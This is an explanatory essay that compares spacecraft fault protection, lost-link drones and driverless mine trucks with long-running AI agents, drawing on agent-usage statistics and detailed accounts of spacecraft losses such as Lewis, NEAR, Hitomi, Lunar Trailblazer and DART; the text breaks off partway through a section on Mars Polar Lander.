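# Spacecraft, military drones and driverless mine trucks as precedents for unsupervised AI agents

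## Three kinds of machine that act with no one ready to take over

Most automation is supervised, meaning that a person watches the machine work and steps in when it fails. An airliner's autopilot, for example, can hold altitude and heading for hours, but it disconnects when it meets conditions outside its limits and leaves the flying to two pilots who are already at the controls. A takeover here means a person taking control in time to affect the outcome.

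Supervising a machine takes more work than it seems to. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) call the belief that automation saves manpower a myth of military buying, because operators take on the extra work of monitoring the machine. But supervision also makes the designer's job much easier. A person handles whatever the software cannot, so nobody has to foresee everything that might go wrong.

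Some machines have to operate with no one ready to take over. A spacecraft near Mars is too far away for anyone to steer it through an emergency, a military drone can lose its radio link in mid-flight, and the newer trucks in some large mines have no driver in the cab. Operators have years of experience running machines this way, and decades in the case of spacecraft. AI agents are much newer, but they now also work for long stretches with nobody watching. How useful the older machines are as precedents for AI agents depends first on why no one is ready to take over, and the reason differs from case to case.

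### Distance, a broken link and an empty cab

Controllers on Earth can't quickly take over a distant spacecraft because radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars (the distance changes as the planets move) and about four hours to reach Neptune. David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT who has written about the teams behind the Mars rovers, gives the rovers' delay as 20 minutes. With that delay, a controller sees a fault 20 minutes after it begins, and a correction can't arrive until at least 40 minutes after it began. In practice it takes longer, since contact is not continuous. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) lists gaps in communication, delay, remoteness and the impossibility of repairing hardware as reasons for automating spacecraft.

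A rover can usually stand still until Earth answers, so delay alone does not force it to act by itself. NASA ran its early Mars rovers this way, with a sizeable team of engineers directing them in detail. A craft has to act by itself when it cannot wait for an answer. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives the example of a fast flyby, in which the craft passes its target too quickly for instructions from the ground to be of use. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024) summarises a similar criterion from NASA, that autonomy becomes necessary when decisions have to come faster than communication allows.

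Drones, by contrast, have a pilot flying them for most of a flight. The pilot of a Predator, the US Air Force's best-known early armed drone, sits in a ground station and controls the aircraft by radio. When that connection fails, which the military calls "lost link", the aircraft can only follow the instructions already on board until the connection returns.

The rest of the flight involves a lot of human labour. In *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own*, an excerpt from his book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), Mindell writes that keeping one patrol of four Predators over a target around the clock takes a crew of more than 150 people. He also writes that more than seventy Predators have been lost in crashes. That number is weak evidence about autonomy, because early military drones were mostly flown remotely, and a crash under a pilot's control is little evidence of what the aircraft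 could do alone. Only the small part of the drone record that covers lost links is relevant here.

Mining companies chose to take the drivers out of their trucks, and a person can still reach a truck if needed. The trucks work on a closed site with its own radio network, and staff in a control room watch the fleet and can stop it. But no one sits in each cab ready to brake, and a controller has many trucks to watch, so supervision is limited by how much attention each truck can get.

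### How long AI agents run alone

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provided the first good data on how long agents work without interruption. It examined turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

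In the same data, users supervised differently as they gained experience. Newcomers let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although an interruption shows only that somebody was watching at that moment.

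By the summer of 2026 the heaviest users were far beyond this. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. On June 11 the median OpenAI employee had it running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, the equivalent of three agents working day and night, which is more than anyone can follow. Outside the company the median user still ran Codex only now and then. Use inside OpenAI kept growing, and by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

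None of these numbers measures unattended time directly. An agent counts the same whether its user is reading along or has gone home, so for typical users the running times probably overstate how much the agent runs unattended. For heavily automated use they may understate it, because Anthropic counted only interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues left out jobs started by batch scripts, which are the least likely to have a person nearby.

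Newer products are designed to run without anyone present at any stage. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a November guide for developers, describes agents that stay in service indefinitely and act without direct supervision. Such an agent is idle most of the time. An event, such as a scheduled task or a signal from another program, activates it. It then does its work, saves a record of what happened and goes idle again.

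People are leaving agents alone for longer, but it is less certain that agents are ready for this. In February Fortune (2026) reported that early users of always-on agents often had to monitor them constantly. The models have improved since then, and Anthropic's guide attributes the revival of always-on agents partly to the models' better judgment about when to check in with the user. But OpenAI's September figures show that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in its longest category, those that would take a person four to eight hours, still needed at least one human intervention.

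The table sets out who could step in for each kind of machine.

| Machine | Who could intervene | How fast | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft beyond the Moon | Controllers on Earth | Minutes to hours, longer between contacts | Commands or new software sent by radio |
| Military drone, link working | Its remote pilot | Seconds | Direct control |
| Military drone, link lost | Nobody | Only once the link returns | None |
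| Driverless mine truck | Control-room staff | Seconds, once someone notices | A stop command over the site network |
| AI agent | The user, or staff who monitor it | Seconds if watching, hours if not | Interrupting it, refusing approval, cutting off its access |

### Was any of them ever unsupervised?

Several scholars would reject the idea of an unsupervised machine altogether. In *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell calls full autonomy a myth, arguing that a machine working entirely without human direction would be useless and that any apparently autonomous system has a "wrapper of human control" that makes it useful. In Mindell's own field, undersea exploration, an autonomous submersible leaves its ship in the morning and may return a day or two later to recharge and offload its data, so people set its task beforehand and inspect the results soon after. Mindell argues that it is better to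 ask where the people are, who they are, and what they do and when.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues reach a similar position in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) by distinguishing two meanings of "autonomy". One is self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, and the other is self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine may have one without the other, and no machine is self-sufficient in every situation. Even a thermostat looks autonomous if its task is narrow enough. They cite a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, as saying that people supervise every machine to some degree.

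Much of this argument is correct, as the Predator shows. It also helps explain why the many scales of autonomy settle few questions. MIT News' *Robots and us* describes a scale from 1 to 10, based on the work of the MIT engineer Tom Sheridan, on which Mindell thinks the best systems aim for a "perfect 5". Baker and Phillips have six levels for spacecraft, modelled on those for cars. Bajwa, in *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems*, has eleven. The two spacecraft scales differ even on the most basic protective response, in which a craft that detects a fault puts itself into safe mode, a minimal and stable condition. Baker and Phillips place this response at level 0, and Bajwa places it at level 3. The Defense Science Board's task force advised the Pentagon to abandon the debate over levels.

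Still, the objection shows only that there are always people somewhere in the system, not that they can act in time. When a Predator loses its link, none of the patrol's 150 people can steer the aircraft until the link is restored. Among the critics, Mindell accepts that machines act on their own for certain periods, and Bradshaw and colleagues note that NASA designed its Remote Agent software for spacecraft on which waiting for instructions from Earth would have hampered the response to urgent problems.

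What matters, then, is whether help can arrive before harm does. A takeover is possible only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to send the command < time until the harm is done.

Suppose an orbiter 20 light-minutes from Earth turns its solar panels away from the Sun and has two hours of battery left. Its signal takes 20 minutes to reach Earth and a command takes 20 minutes to go back, so engineers have 80 minutes to notice the problem and agree on a fix, which may be enough. If no antenna on Earth is listening for the next three hours, the engineers cannot help, and the craft survives only if its own software turns the panels back toward the Sun.

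Signals reach mine trucks and AI agents almost instantly, so whether a person can intervene in time depends mostly on how soon they notice a problem. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres in four and a half seconds, which leaves little time for a controller who is looking at another truck. An agent can delete a file or send an email faster than its user can read what it is about to do. The speed of light sets the delay for spacecraft, but the time available to stop an agent is partly a matter of choice, because an operator can require approval before certain actions, though this slows everything down. Anthropic describes effective oversight as being in a position to intervene when it matters, without having to approve every step.

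Late help may also be good enough if the damage can be undone. In a sample of nearly one million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. But Claude did the classifying, and it looked at each action in isolation, so the figures could leave out irreversible damage caused by a series of steps that are each easy to reverse.

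Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish a machine's self-directedness (its freedom to act) from its self-sufficiency (its ability to manage on its own). They call it over-trust when people give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A broken communications link has the same effect even if nobody chose to trust the machine, because its self-directedness jumps to the maximum while its self-sufficiency stays the same.

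A machine that acts with no one ready to take over needs a safe state, a condition it can hold without doing or suffering harm until someone attends to it. To reach one, it relies on its state estimate, which is its calculation of its position, motion and condition. The estimate can be wrong, as it was aboard DART, a NASA spacecraft that in 2005 ran into the satellite it was supposed to approach. When this protection fails, the result may be a mishap, the US military's term for an unplanned event that causes death, injury, or damage to equipment or property. Some machines can find a safe state more easily than others. A truck can often stop, and a spacecraft can point its solar panels at the Sun and wait for weeks, but a drone can circle only until its fuel runs out. For an AI agent, stopping may be harmless, or it may leave a company's database half converted from one format to another.

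## How spacecraft protect themselves, and when the protection caused the loss

Fault protection is the software and hardware that put a spacecraft into its safe state, called safe mode, without waiting for the ground. *Fault Protection* (1995), a design guide from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, allows a spacecraft to handle a fault itself only if controllers cannot practicably do so or if a response is needed within two weeks. People on the ground always diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to normal operation.

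### From a bad reading to safe mode

The process starts with a monitor, a routine that compares one measurement, such as a voltage, with a limit engineers chose. A single reading beyond the limit usually triggers no response. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes monitors that filter out momentary glitches by counting consecutive bad readings and requesting a response only when the count reaches a set number.

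Choosing that number means trading speed against false alarms. The Saturn orbiter Cassini had 192 power switches that cosmic rays could trip by accident. Its engineers wrote a monitor that checked one switch per second and responded if it found the same one tripped on three passes in a row. Each pass took 192 seconds, so six to ten minutes could go by before the monitor responded to a trip. That was soon enough for most of the equipment. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, counted 33 such trips up to that year.

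Once the count reaches its limit, the software runs a response, a fixed list of instructions that engineers wrote in advance. Under JPL's guide, mild steps come before drastic ones. Some responses have to begin without the main computer. If one of Cassini's three nuclear power units short-circuited, the voltage would drop and the computer would shut down. The power electronics would therefore act first, disconnecting all three units, switching off everything inessential, restoring the voltage and restarting the essential equipment. The software would then reconnect the healthy units and put Cassini into safe mode.

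A spacecraft enters safe mode when no more specific response will fix a fault. It drops its current command sequence, switches off its instruments, and turns to an orientation that maintains its power supply and keeps its parts from getting too hot or too cold. It must also be able to receive commands from Earth, so it usually changes to a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam does not need exact pointing. When these needs conflict, JPL's guide puts safe hardware first, then a working receiver, then a working transmitter. Putting the receiver before the transmitter makes sense, because controllers can still repair a craft that receives their commands but cannot reply.

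JPL expects a spacecraft to hold safe mode for at least two weeks. The wide beam used in this mode carries data slowly. Cassini sent five bits per second in safe mode, and once it was orbiting Saturn, a two-week recovery could have thrown it off course. Its engineers added a step that switched to the main antenna an hour after safe mode began, which raised the rate to 1,896 bits per second.

The guide also allows designers to assume that a second fault will not occur until the spacecraft has finished responding to the first. They do not have to guard against operators' mistakes or, usually, against errors in the spacecraft's own design. These limits keep the software simple, but Cassini's record suggests that they leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. Morgan lists six occasions between 1998 and 2010 when Cassini entered safe mode, none of which began with a part wearing out or breaking.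 Two happened because controllers had left something out of a command sequence, two because of cosmic rays, one because of an oversensitive software setting, and one because a star camera was out of line with its twin.

### When no command arrives

When a spacecraft receives no signals from Earth, its software cannot determine whether the receiver has failed, the antenna is pointing the wrong way or controllers have nothing to send. Designers handle this with a command-loss timer. Cassini's timer counted down from several days, and every command from Earth reset it. If it reached zero, the software treated the craft as no longer able to receive commands.

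It then put Cassini into safe mode and waited 15 hours for controllers to try again. Next it swapped antennas and radio parts one group at a time, with five to seven hours between swaps so that a signal could travel to Earth and back at least twice. The whole sequence took about five days and 20 hours. At the end, Cassini switched to its second computer and started over, and it would have kept repeating the sequence until a command got through. JPL's other responses shut themselves off after their last step so that a false alarm can't keep a craft looping forever. The command-loss response keeps running because a craft that stops trying to receive commands is lost anyway.

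Voyager 2 had an even simpler fallback when it lost contact in 2023. On 21 July, controllers sent the probe a routine series of commands containing a mistake, which turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. Voyager 2 was almost 20 billion kilometres away, and at that distance two degrees was enough to cut off both commands and data. But the probe carried instructions to reset its orientation several times a year, and the next reset was due on 15 October. If controllers had been unable to restore contact themselves, the reset would probably have done so after 86 days.

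Controllers restored contact sooner than that. On 1 August NASA's antennas picked up the probe's carrier signal, a radio tone that carries no data, which showed that the transmitter still worked. The next day controllers used a station near Canberra to send a command at high power, hoping that enough of the signal would reach the mispointed antenna. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the reply took as long to come back. On 4 August Voyager 2 was returning data again.

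So the October reset was not needed, but it meant that the attempt from Canberra was not the last chance. The reset would also have run on its scheduled date even if the software had not detected a problem. Voyager could wait for it because nuclear generators power the probe whichever way it points. A solar-powered craft that faces the wrong way may run out of power within hours.

### When stopping is the greater danger

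Cassini had to fire its engine when it reached Saturn in July 2004, or it would have flown past. A false alarm that shut the engine down could have ended the mission. JPL's guide puts finishing such critical events ahead of the craft's safety, the reverse of the usual order. Designers may switch off some monitors beforehand so that a bad reading can't interrupt the event. For the Saturn burn, Cassini's designers planned to do without the routines that guarded its fuel tanks against excess pressure, because they judged excess pressure extremely unlikely.

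A month after launch, that judgement looked much weaker. A pressure regulator was leaking at 1,700 cubic centimetres a minute, a thousand times the worst rate seen in testing, probably because a particle of debris had stuck in it. The engineers had more than six years to work around this. They kept a valve closed until 70 seconds before the burn and added protection against the new ways this arrangement could fail. The burn went well. A landing raises the same conflict but leaves much less time to resolve it.

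### Lewis: a safe mode that could not hold still

NASA launched Lewis, a small Earth-observing satellite built by TRW, on 23 August 1997 and lost contact with it three days later. Its safe mode was supposed to keep the solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours without help. According to NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998), the design of that mode was flawed.

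In safe mode, Lewis pointed its middle axis at the Sun. A rigid body has three natural axes of rotation, and spin about the middle one is unstable, which is why a book tossed with a spin about its middle-length side starts to tumble. Thrusters can hold such a body steady if the software has measurements of its rotation. Lewis had a single gyroscope, which measured rotation about the other two axes but not about the one pointing at the Sun.

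On 25 August, after a missed contact, the controllers found Lewis out of control with its battery partly drained, and they did not know why. They put it back into safe mode, watched it hold steady for four hours while the battery charged, and then left for about nine hours of rest. TRW had only one crew for the whole checkout period.

While they were away, the thrusters fired more and more to keep the satellite pointed. The software treated the heavy firing as a fault, so it shut off the first set of thrusters and switched to the backup computer. When the backup thrusters also fired too often, it shut those off too. Shutting off a thruster makes sense when it is stuck open, but here the thrusters were the only thing still controlling the satellite. Without them, it drifted into a flat spin with its panels edge-on to the Sun.

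Ground stations could have picked up the start of Lewis's spin, but the controllers had not come back to work. By the time they noticed, the battery had lost 72 per cent of its charge, and by the next contact it had lost 82 per cent. Each contact lasted only about five minutes. The controllers sent commands for three one-second thruster pulses to slow the spin, but they had addressed two incorrectly, so only the first ran. Nobody heard from Lewis again, and it burned up in the atmosphere on 28 September.

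The ground crew left Lewis unattended because they trusted its safe mode. Signal delay was not a factor, because Lewis was in low Earth orbit. NASA's *Monitoring of On-orbit Spacecraft Health and Performance During Early Mission Checkout* (1998), a lesson drawn from the loss, blames a "false belief" that a stable safe mode would catch any problem. Later NASA guidance for small satellites, *On-Orbit Fault Recovery*, warns that automation with minimal staffing works only while the system behaves normally. Lewis had had about a dozen anomalies in four days, and four of them were unresolved.

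### NEAR: a false alarm and a missing command

On 20 December 1998 the probe NEAR began a planned 15-minute engine burn to catch up with the asteroid Eros, but the engine shut down within a fraction of a second. The review board's final report, *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), traces the shutdown to a limit that engineers had set too low.

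NEAR's software monitored sideways acceleration, which would mean that the engine was pushing the craft off course. The limit was 0.10 metres per second squared, but the normal jolt from starting the engine probably exceeded 0.15. The software averaged four readings, which covered only 0.04 seconds, too short a period to smooth out the jolt. Engineers had seen a similar jolt in July 1997, the only earlier time the engine had fired in space, but had missed what it meant. The board thought the software should have briefly ignored the sensor at ignition.

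NEAR could recover from an aborted burn and carried a script for doing so, but the script lacked a command. The craft began a 19-degree turn towards its safe attitude using thrusters instead of its reaction wheels, spinning wheels that turn a craft without using fuel. It then lost control of its attitude. Its signal disappeared 37 seconds after the abort and did not return for 27 hours.

During that time NEAR fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel. Its solar panels turned away from the Sun, the voltage fell, and the low-voltage protection switched off the data recorder, which erased the detailed record of the event. The software eventually steadied the craft in its lowest safe mode, rotating once every three hours with its panels facing the Sun. A radio signal took more than 20 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers could not have steered NEAR through the tumble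 even with a working link.

The mission survived. NEAR took more than 1,000 pictures as it passed Eros on 23 December, and a second burn on 3 January 1999 put it on course to arrive 13 months late. Santo (2002) reports in *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance* that it then spent a year orbiting the asteroid. It had little or no fuel to spare for this.

It is hard to say whether fault protection did more good or harm. It kept the battery from running flat, but the board thought it might also have prolonged the recovery. The board ran more than 128 simulations on copies of the flight computers but could not reproduce the whole sequence of events, and could explain only about the first 47 minutes. The protection ended the tumble quickly in the simulations but not in space.

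### Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi: working from a false picture

Mars Global Surveyor had been in space for almost ten years when NASA lost it in November 2006. NASA's review board traced the loss to an error five months earlier. Controllers had been correcting a small mismatch between the orbiter's two computers and wrote the new values to the wrong place in memory. This corrupted the stored limit on how far the solar panels could turn and the stored antenna direction for safe mode. Neither change had a visible effect at first.

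On 2 November a routine command drove a solar panel against its mechanical stop. The software registered this as a jammed joint and put the orbiter into safe mode, which turned it towards the Sun and exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight. The charging software interpreted the battery's rising temperature as overcharging and cut off the current. The other battery could not carry the load alone. Safe mode also pointed the antenna in the wrong direction, so the orbiter could not transmit any of this, and both batteries had probably run down within about 11 hours. Safe mode did not check whether the orbiter's attitude would keep its temperature safe, which is a basic requirement of a safe state.

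The Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi lasted just over five weeks. On 26 March 2016, after a planned turn, its computer calculated that the satellite was rotating at about 21.7 degrees an hour when it was still. The reaction wheels acted to counter the calculated rotation, which set the satellite rotating. Readings from the star tracker, a camera that determines the satellite's orientation from the stars, could have corrected the mistake, but the software rejected them because they differed too much from the calculated orientation.

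The wheels sped up towards their limit. Hitomi then went into safe mode and fired its thrusters to try to stop the spin. JAXA, Japan's space agency, had loaded new thruster settings a month earlier, because extending the telescope's boom had changed how the satellite's mass was distributed. The settings were wrong, so the thrusters made the satellite spin faster until the solar panels and the boom broke off, a little over six hours after the false rotation began. JAXA gave up on the satellite in April, having spent about 31 billion yen on it.

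JPL's guide recommends using direct measurements rather than calculated ones to detect faults. Hitomi's software instead used the satellite's calculated attitude to determine whether it was facing the Sun, without checking against a Sun sensor. When its state estimate was wrong, the software had no independent way to detect the error.

### Lunar Trailblazer: four hours of contact and no control

Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million NASA probe meant to map water on the Moon, launched on 26 February 2025. Controllers lost contact with it the next day. A year later, NPR (2026) obtained the review board's findings through a freedom of information request. The *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (Melito, 2025) attributes the loss to "many erroneous on-board fault management actions" together with a mistake in pointing the solar panels. The board thought any one of these problems would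 have been recoverable given enough time.

The pointing mistake was a wrong sign in the instructions that safe mode used to aim the panels. It turned them 180 degrees away from the Sun, so each time the probe entered safe mode to protect itself, it cut off its own power.

False alarms repeatedly sent the spacecraft into safe mode. One monitor for excess voltage had a limit that was far too low, and it triggered four times when the voltage was fine. Because of a bug, the response didn't stop the safe-mode instructions already running, so two sets of commands for moving the panels ran at once and the computer rebooted. A separate fault response kept resetting the power supply because of an unreliable connection with the computer, and these resets switched off the radio.

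Controllers found the pointing mistake and turned the panels back, but they did not save the correction in permanent memory, so the next reset brought the mistake back. Later they could detect the probe's carrier signal for four hours, and they had commands ready to turn the panels and correct the limits. But the radio had restarted with the wrong settings and could not accept commands or send data. It started correctly on its third restart, and the battery ran out within five minutes.

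The probe was so close that a signal reached it in about a second. Controllers had noticed the problem and decided what to do, but the takeover failed because they had no means of sending the command. The team was also short of people, with no designated group for handling anomalies and some members working shifts of more than 24 hours. When the signal first disappeared, at about 4:30 a.m. in California, the on-call specialists were absent. They joined between 6 and 8 a.m.

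Better testing should have caught the pointing mistake. Lockheed Martin, which built the probe, never ran a full test of panel pointing with the final flight software. An earlier test of the motors had shown the two panels rotating in opposite directions, but engineers closed the query with a note that the software allowed for this. A power specialist had also worked out the right voltage limit, but the software never included it. Engineers had seen the power supply reset itself on the ground, but had no time to replace it, so they wrote fault protection to cope with the resets. The board criticised this practice because nobody knew what caused the resets.

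Organisations around the world spent months listening for Lunar Trailblazer. Radar and telescopes showed it spinning slowly as it headed into deep space, according to JPL's *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends*.

### When the assumptions no longer hold

A safe state protects a machine only if the assumptions behind it are true when the machine needs protection. In these five cases, the responses mostly did what engineers had written them to do, but they started from a wrong reading of the situation or relied on a wrong setting.

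| Spacecraft | What the protection assumed | What was true | Time without effective help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Heavy thruster firing meant a thruster fault | The satellite was unstable and could not measure one rotation | Part of a nine-hour rest period |
| NEAR | A sideways jolt meant a badly aimed engine | Every engine start caused a jolt | 27 hours |
| Mars Global Surveyor | A hot battery meant overcharging | Sunlight was heating the battery | About 11 hours until the batteries ran down |
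| Hitomi | The calculated rotation was real | The satellite was still | A little over 6 hours |
| Lunar Trailblazer | Safe mode pointed the panels at the Sun | It pointed them away | 4 hours with a carrier signal but no control |

All five also had a mistake in software or settings used only in an emergency. Lunar Trailblazer's wrong sign was in the safe-mode instructions, and NEAR's missing command was in the script for an aborted burn. Mars Global Surveyor flew for five months with a bad safe-mode antenna direction, and Hitomi for a month with bad thruster settings. Because normal flight doesn't use the emergency software or settings, months without trouble are very little evidence that a safe mode works.

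The remedy is to test the emergency software itself, and to retest it after every change. *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned*, by Cancro and Trela (2009), shows how easily a retest can be skipped. STEREO was a pair of NASA spacecraft that watched the Sun. Its engineers had 31 fault protection tests and chose ten to repeat whenever the software changed. A test outside those ten, which simulated a fault in the onboard clock, made the craft stop responding. The engineers fixed the bug and ran the test again, but stopped using it once it passed. Later versions of the software brought the flaw back. The team found out only because colleagues were using the old tests to check a simulator.

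Testing in flight carries its own risk. On 1 October 2014 NASA lost contact with one of the pair, STEREO-B, during a trial of its command-loss timer. The craft was about to spend months out of contact behind the Sun, and controllers had let the timer run out to check that it would restart the craft, which it did. A faulty gyroscope unit then probably indicated a rotation that was not happening, and the thrusters set the craft spinning when they fired to counter it. The trial was reasonable, since the craft would have had to go through the same restart without help from controllers a few months later.

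Engineers have concluded that no single safeguard is enough. A NASA guide to steering and controlling spacecraft, *Best Practices for the Design, Development, and Operation of Robust and Reliable...* (Dennehy, 2023), recommends overlapping layers of design practice, independent review, inspection and testing, because none of them works perfectly. It also warns that complexity reduces reliability. That applies to fault protection too, since each added response is more software that may be wrong. On Lunar Trailblazer, the responses interfered with one another.

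### How often safe mode works

Anyone who judges safe mode by the famous losses will think it much worse than it is, because disasters produce long investigation reports while successful recoveries rarely get more than a short news item. SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025), a typical example of such an item, reported that Juno had entered safe mode around its 71st close approach to Jupiter and had since resumed normal operations.

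Engineers at JPL and elsewhere compiled the best published count, a database of 240 safe-mode entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft launched since 1989. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) fitted statistical curves to it in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*. On average, a craft went 245 days between entries and took about 56 hours to recover, so it spent roughly one per cent of its time in safe mode. The recoveries seem to fall into two groups, with about 95 per cent taking two days on average and the rest about nine.

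Their curve for the gaps between entries is

probability of no new entry within t days = exp(−(t/228)^0.87).

An exponent below 1 means that a new entry is most likely soon after the last one, whereas with an exponent of 1 the risk would be the same every day. The formula gives a 16 per cent chance of another entry within 30 days, compared with about 12 per cent if entries came at a constant rate with the same average. Perhaps controllers sometimes restart a craft before they have fully fixed it. But mixing reliable and unreliable spacecraft in one database would produce the same pattern, so the curve alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

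Pujari and colleagues wanted to know how much working time future missions would lose, so they did not calculate how many entries ended in the loss of a spacecraft. NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions* includes Mars Global Surveyor and STEREO-B, both interplanetary craft of this period. Two losses in some 240 entries gives a rough rate of just under one per cent, though the true rate could be a few times higher if other losses belong in the count. Lewis and Hitomi are excluded because they orbited Earth and the database covers only interplanetary craft.

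The analysis behind the one per cent failure rate left out cascades, in which one safe-mode entry leads to another, and a cascade of responses destroyed Lunar Trailblazer. Nearly all the entries also came from missions with a team of engineers on the ground who could take over within days, so the figure is the failure rate of safe mode and those engineers together.

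## Landings and dockings that cannot be stopped partway

Safe mode works because a craft in open space can usually wait for days while engineers look for the fault. A descending lander has no safe state to enter until it is on the ground, because its engines can slow the fall only while they have fuel, and it crashes if they stop early.

*Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) calls a step like this a "hard" critical event, meaning that nobody can reverse the consequences if it fails. After a failed "soft" event, engineers may still find a workaround. Hayden and Tumer concentrate on the last moment before a craft is committed, when one more reading could still change the decision. A lander's software makes several such decisions in quick succession, including when to drop the parachute and when to cut the engines, and bases each one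 on its state estimate.

Controllers on Earth can't make decisions for a craft while it is landing on Mars. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had a planned descent of about five and a half minutes, and a signal needs at least six minutes to travel to Mars and back. Docking leaves a little more room for error, because the approaching craft can often back away from its target. But it can only do this safely if its software has the target's position roughly right.

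### DART: a collision at walking pace

NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, on 15 April 2005. Over 24 hours, it was supposed to find MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite, and manoeuvre around it at close range without help from the ground. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the spacecraft had no way to receive commands, a choice NASA describes as consistent with the aim of demonstrating autonomous technology.

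DART's navigation software kept a running estimate of the craft's position and speed, which it corrected with measurements, at first mainly from GPS receivers. In its simplest form, such a correction is

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction).

The gain determines how far each measurement moves the estimate. If the software predicts a distance of 100 metres and the sensor measures 110, a gain of 0.5 gives a new estimate of 105 metres, while a gain of 0.1 gives 101. A low gain protects the estimate from noisy measurements but makes the software slow to correct a wrong estimate.

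When DART's estimate and its measurements differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again with position and velocity from the main GPS receiver. That receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, enough to shift the estimated position by 108 metres in three minutes if uncorrected. The software gave measurements too little weight to correct the error, so the estimate drifted away from them until the difference reached the limit again. The software then reset and loaded the same wrong velocity, repeating this cycle about once every three minutes throughout the mission. The thrusters used up fuel responding to the bad estimates.

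Several mistakes on the ground had made this possible. The velocity error was a known bug, but the team had never installed a fix for it. Most of the team thought the software ignored the velocity reading, because the change that made the software use it, only after a reset, was poorly documented. The simulated receiver in the preflight tests measured velocity perfectly, so the tests could not reveal the problem. The navigation system was supposed to tolerate an error of 2 metres per second, more than three times the real one.

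Engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch, after correcting a missing unit conversion in one of their simulations. They wanted to improve DART's simulated performance near the satellite, but had too little time left to test the change properly. Investigators later showed that the original, higher gain would have ended the cycle of resets.

On its final approach, DART used a laser sensor that bounced light off targets on MUBLCOM. Within 200 metres, the sensor could measure distance as well as direction. But the software would start using the distance measurements only after DART had flown through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the sensor continued to provide only direction, which became more accurate as DART got closer. DART steered straight at the satellite without an accurate measure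 of how far away it was.

A collision-avoidance system came on 1 minute and 23 seconds before the impact. At impact, DART was closing at 1.5 metres per second, but its navigation software calculated that it was 130 metres from MUBLCOM and retreating at 0.3 metres per second. If DART had been closing at 1.5 metres per second since the system came on, it would have covered about 125 metres, so there may have been room to avoid the satellite. The system failed because it took its position and speed from the same navigation data that was steering DART into the satellite. It could therefore have caught a mistake in the steering but not one in the data.

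NASA's investigators recommended that future craft of this kind carry a collision sensor completely independent of the main navigation sensors. They also criticised the team's fault analysis, which had considered what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not if it kept running but performed poorly.

People on the ground saw signs of trouble well before the collision. They noticed navigation irregularities during the first eight hours, and when DART left its waiting orbit for the close approach, they saw it using far too much fuel. They realized the mission would probably end early but could do nothing, because DART had no command receiver. With one, they might have called off the approach, although they expected DART to run out of fuel and did not foresee a collision. DART could have carried a receiver and still been a fair test of autonomy, provided nobody used it.

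The damage was slight. The impact pushed MUBLCOM into a higher orbit, and the satellite returned to service after an automatic reset. Nearly four minutes after the impact, DART's software registered the fuel as almost gone, though about 30 per cent remained, and the craft left for its disposal orbit as planned. It had met none of its 14 objectives for close-range flight.

Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told reporters that "this almost worked" (Malik, 2006, *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says*). He believed that DART would not have failed if any one of the causes had been absent, and that the designers might have avoided the failure by listening to the experts they were paying for advice. But if the failure required several mistakes together, a successful flight would have left most of them undiscovered.

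### Three landers that acted as if they had landed

Mars Polar Lander disappeared on 3 December 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor so that the software could detect touchdown and shut down the engines. Engineering tests had shown that the legs could produce a false touchdown signal as they unfolded during the descent, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. The software was supposed to ignore these signals until the lander was 40 metres above the surface, when it switched off the radar. But it probably still had the false signal in memory then and cut the engines in mid-air.

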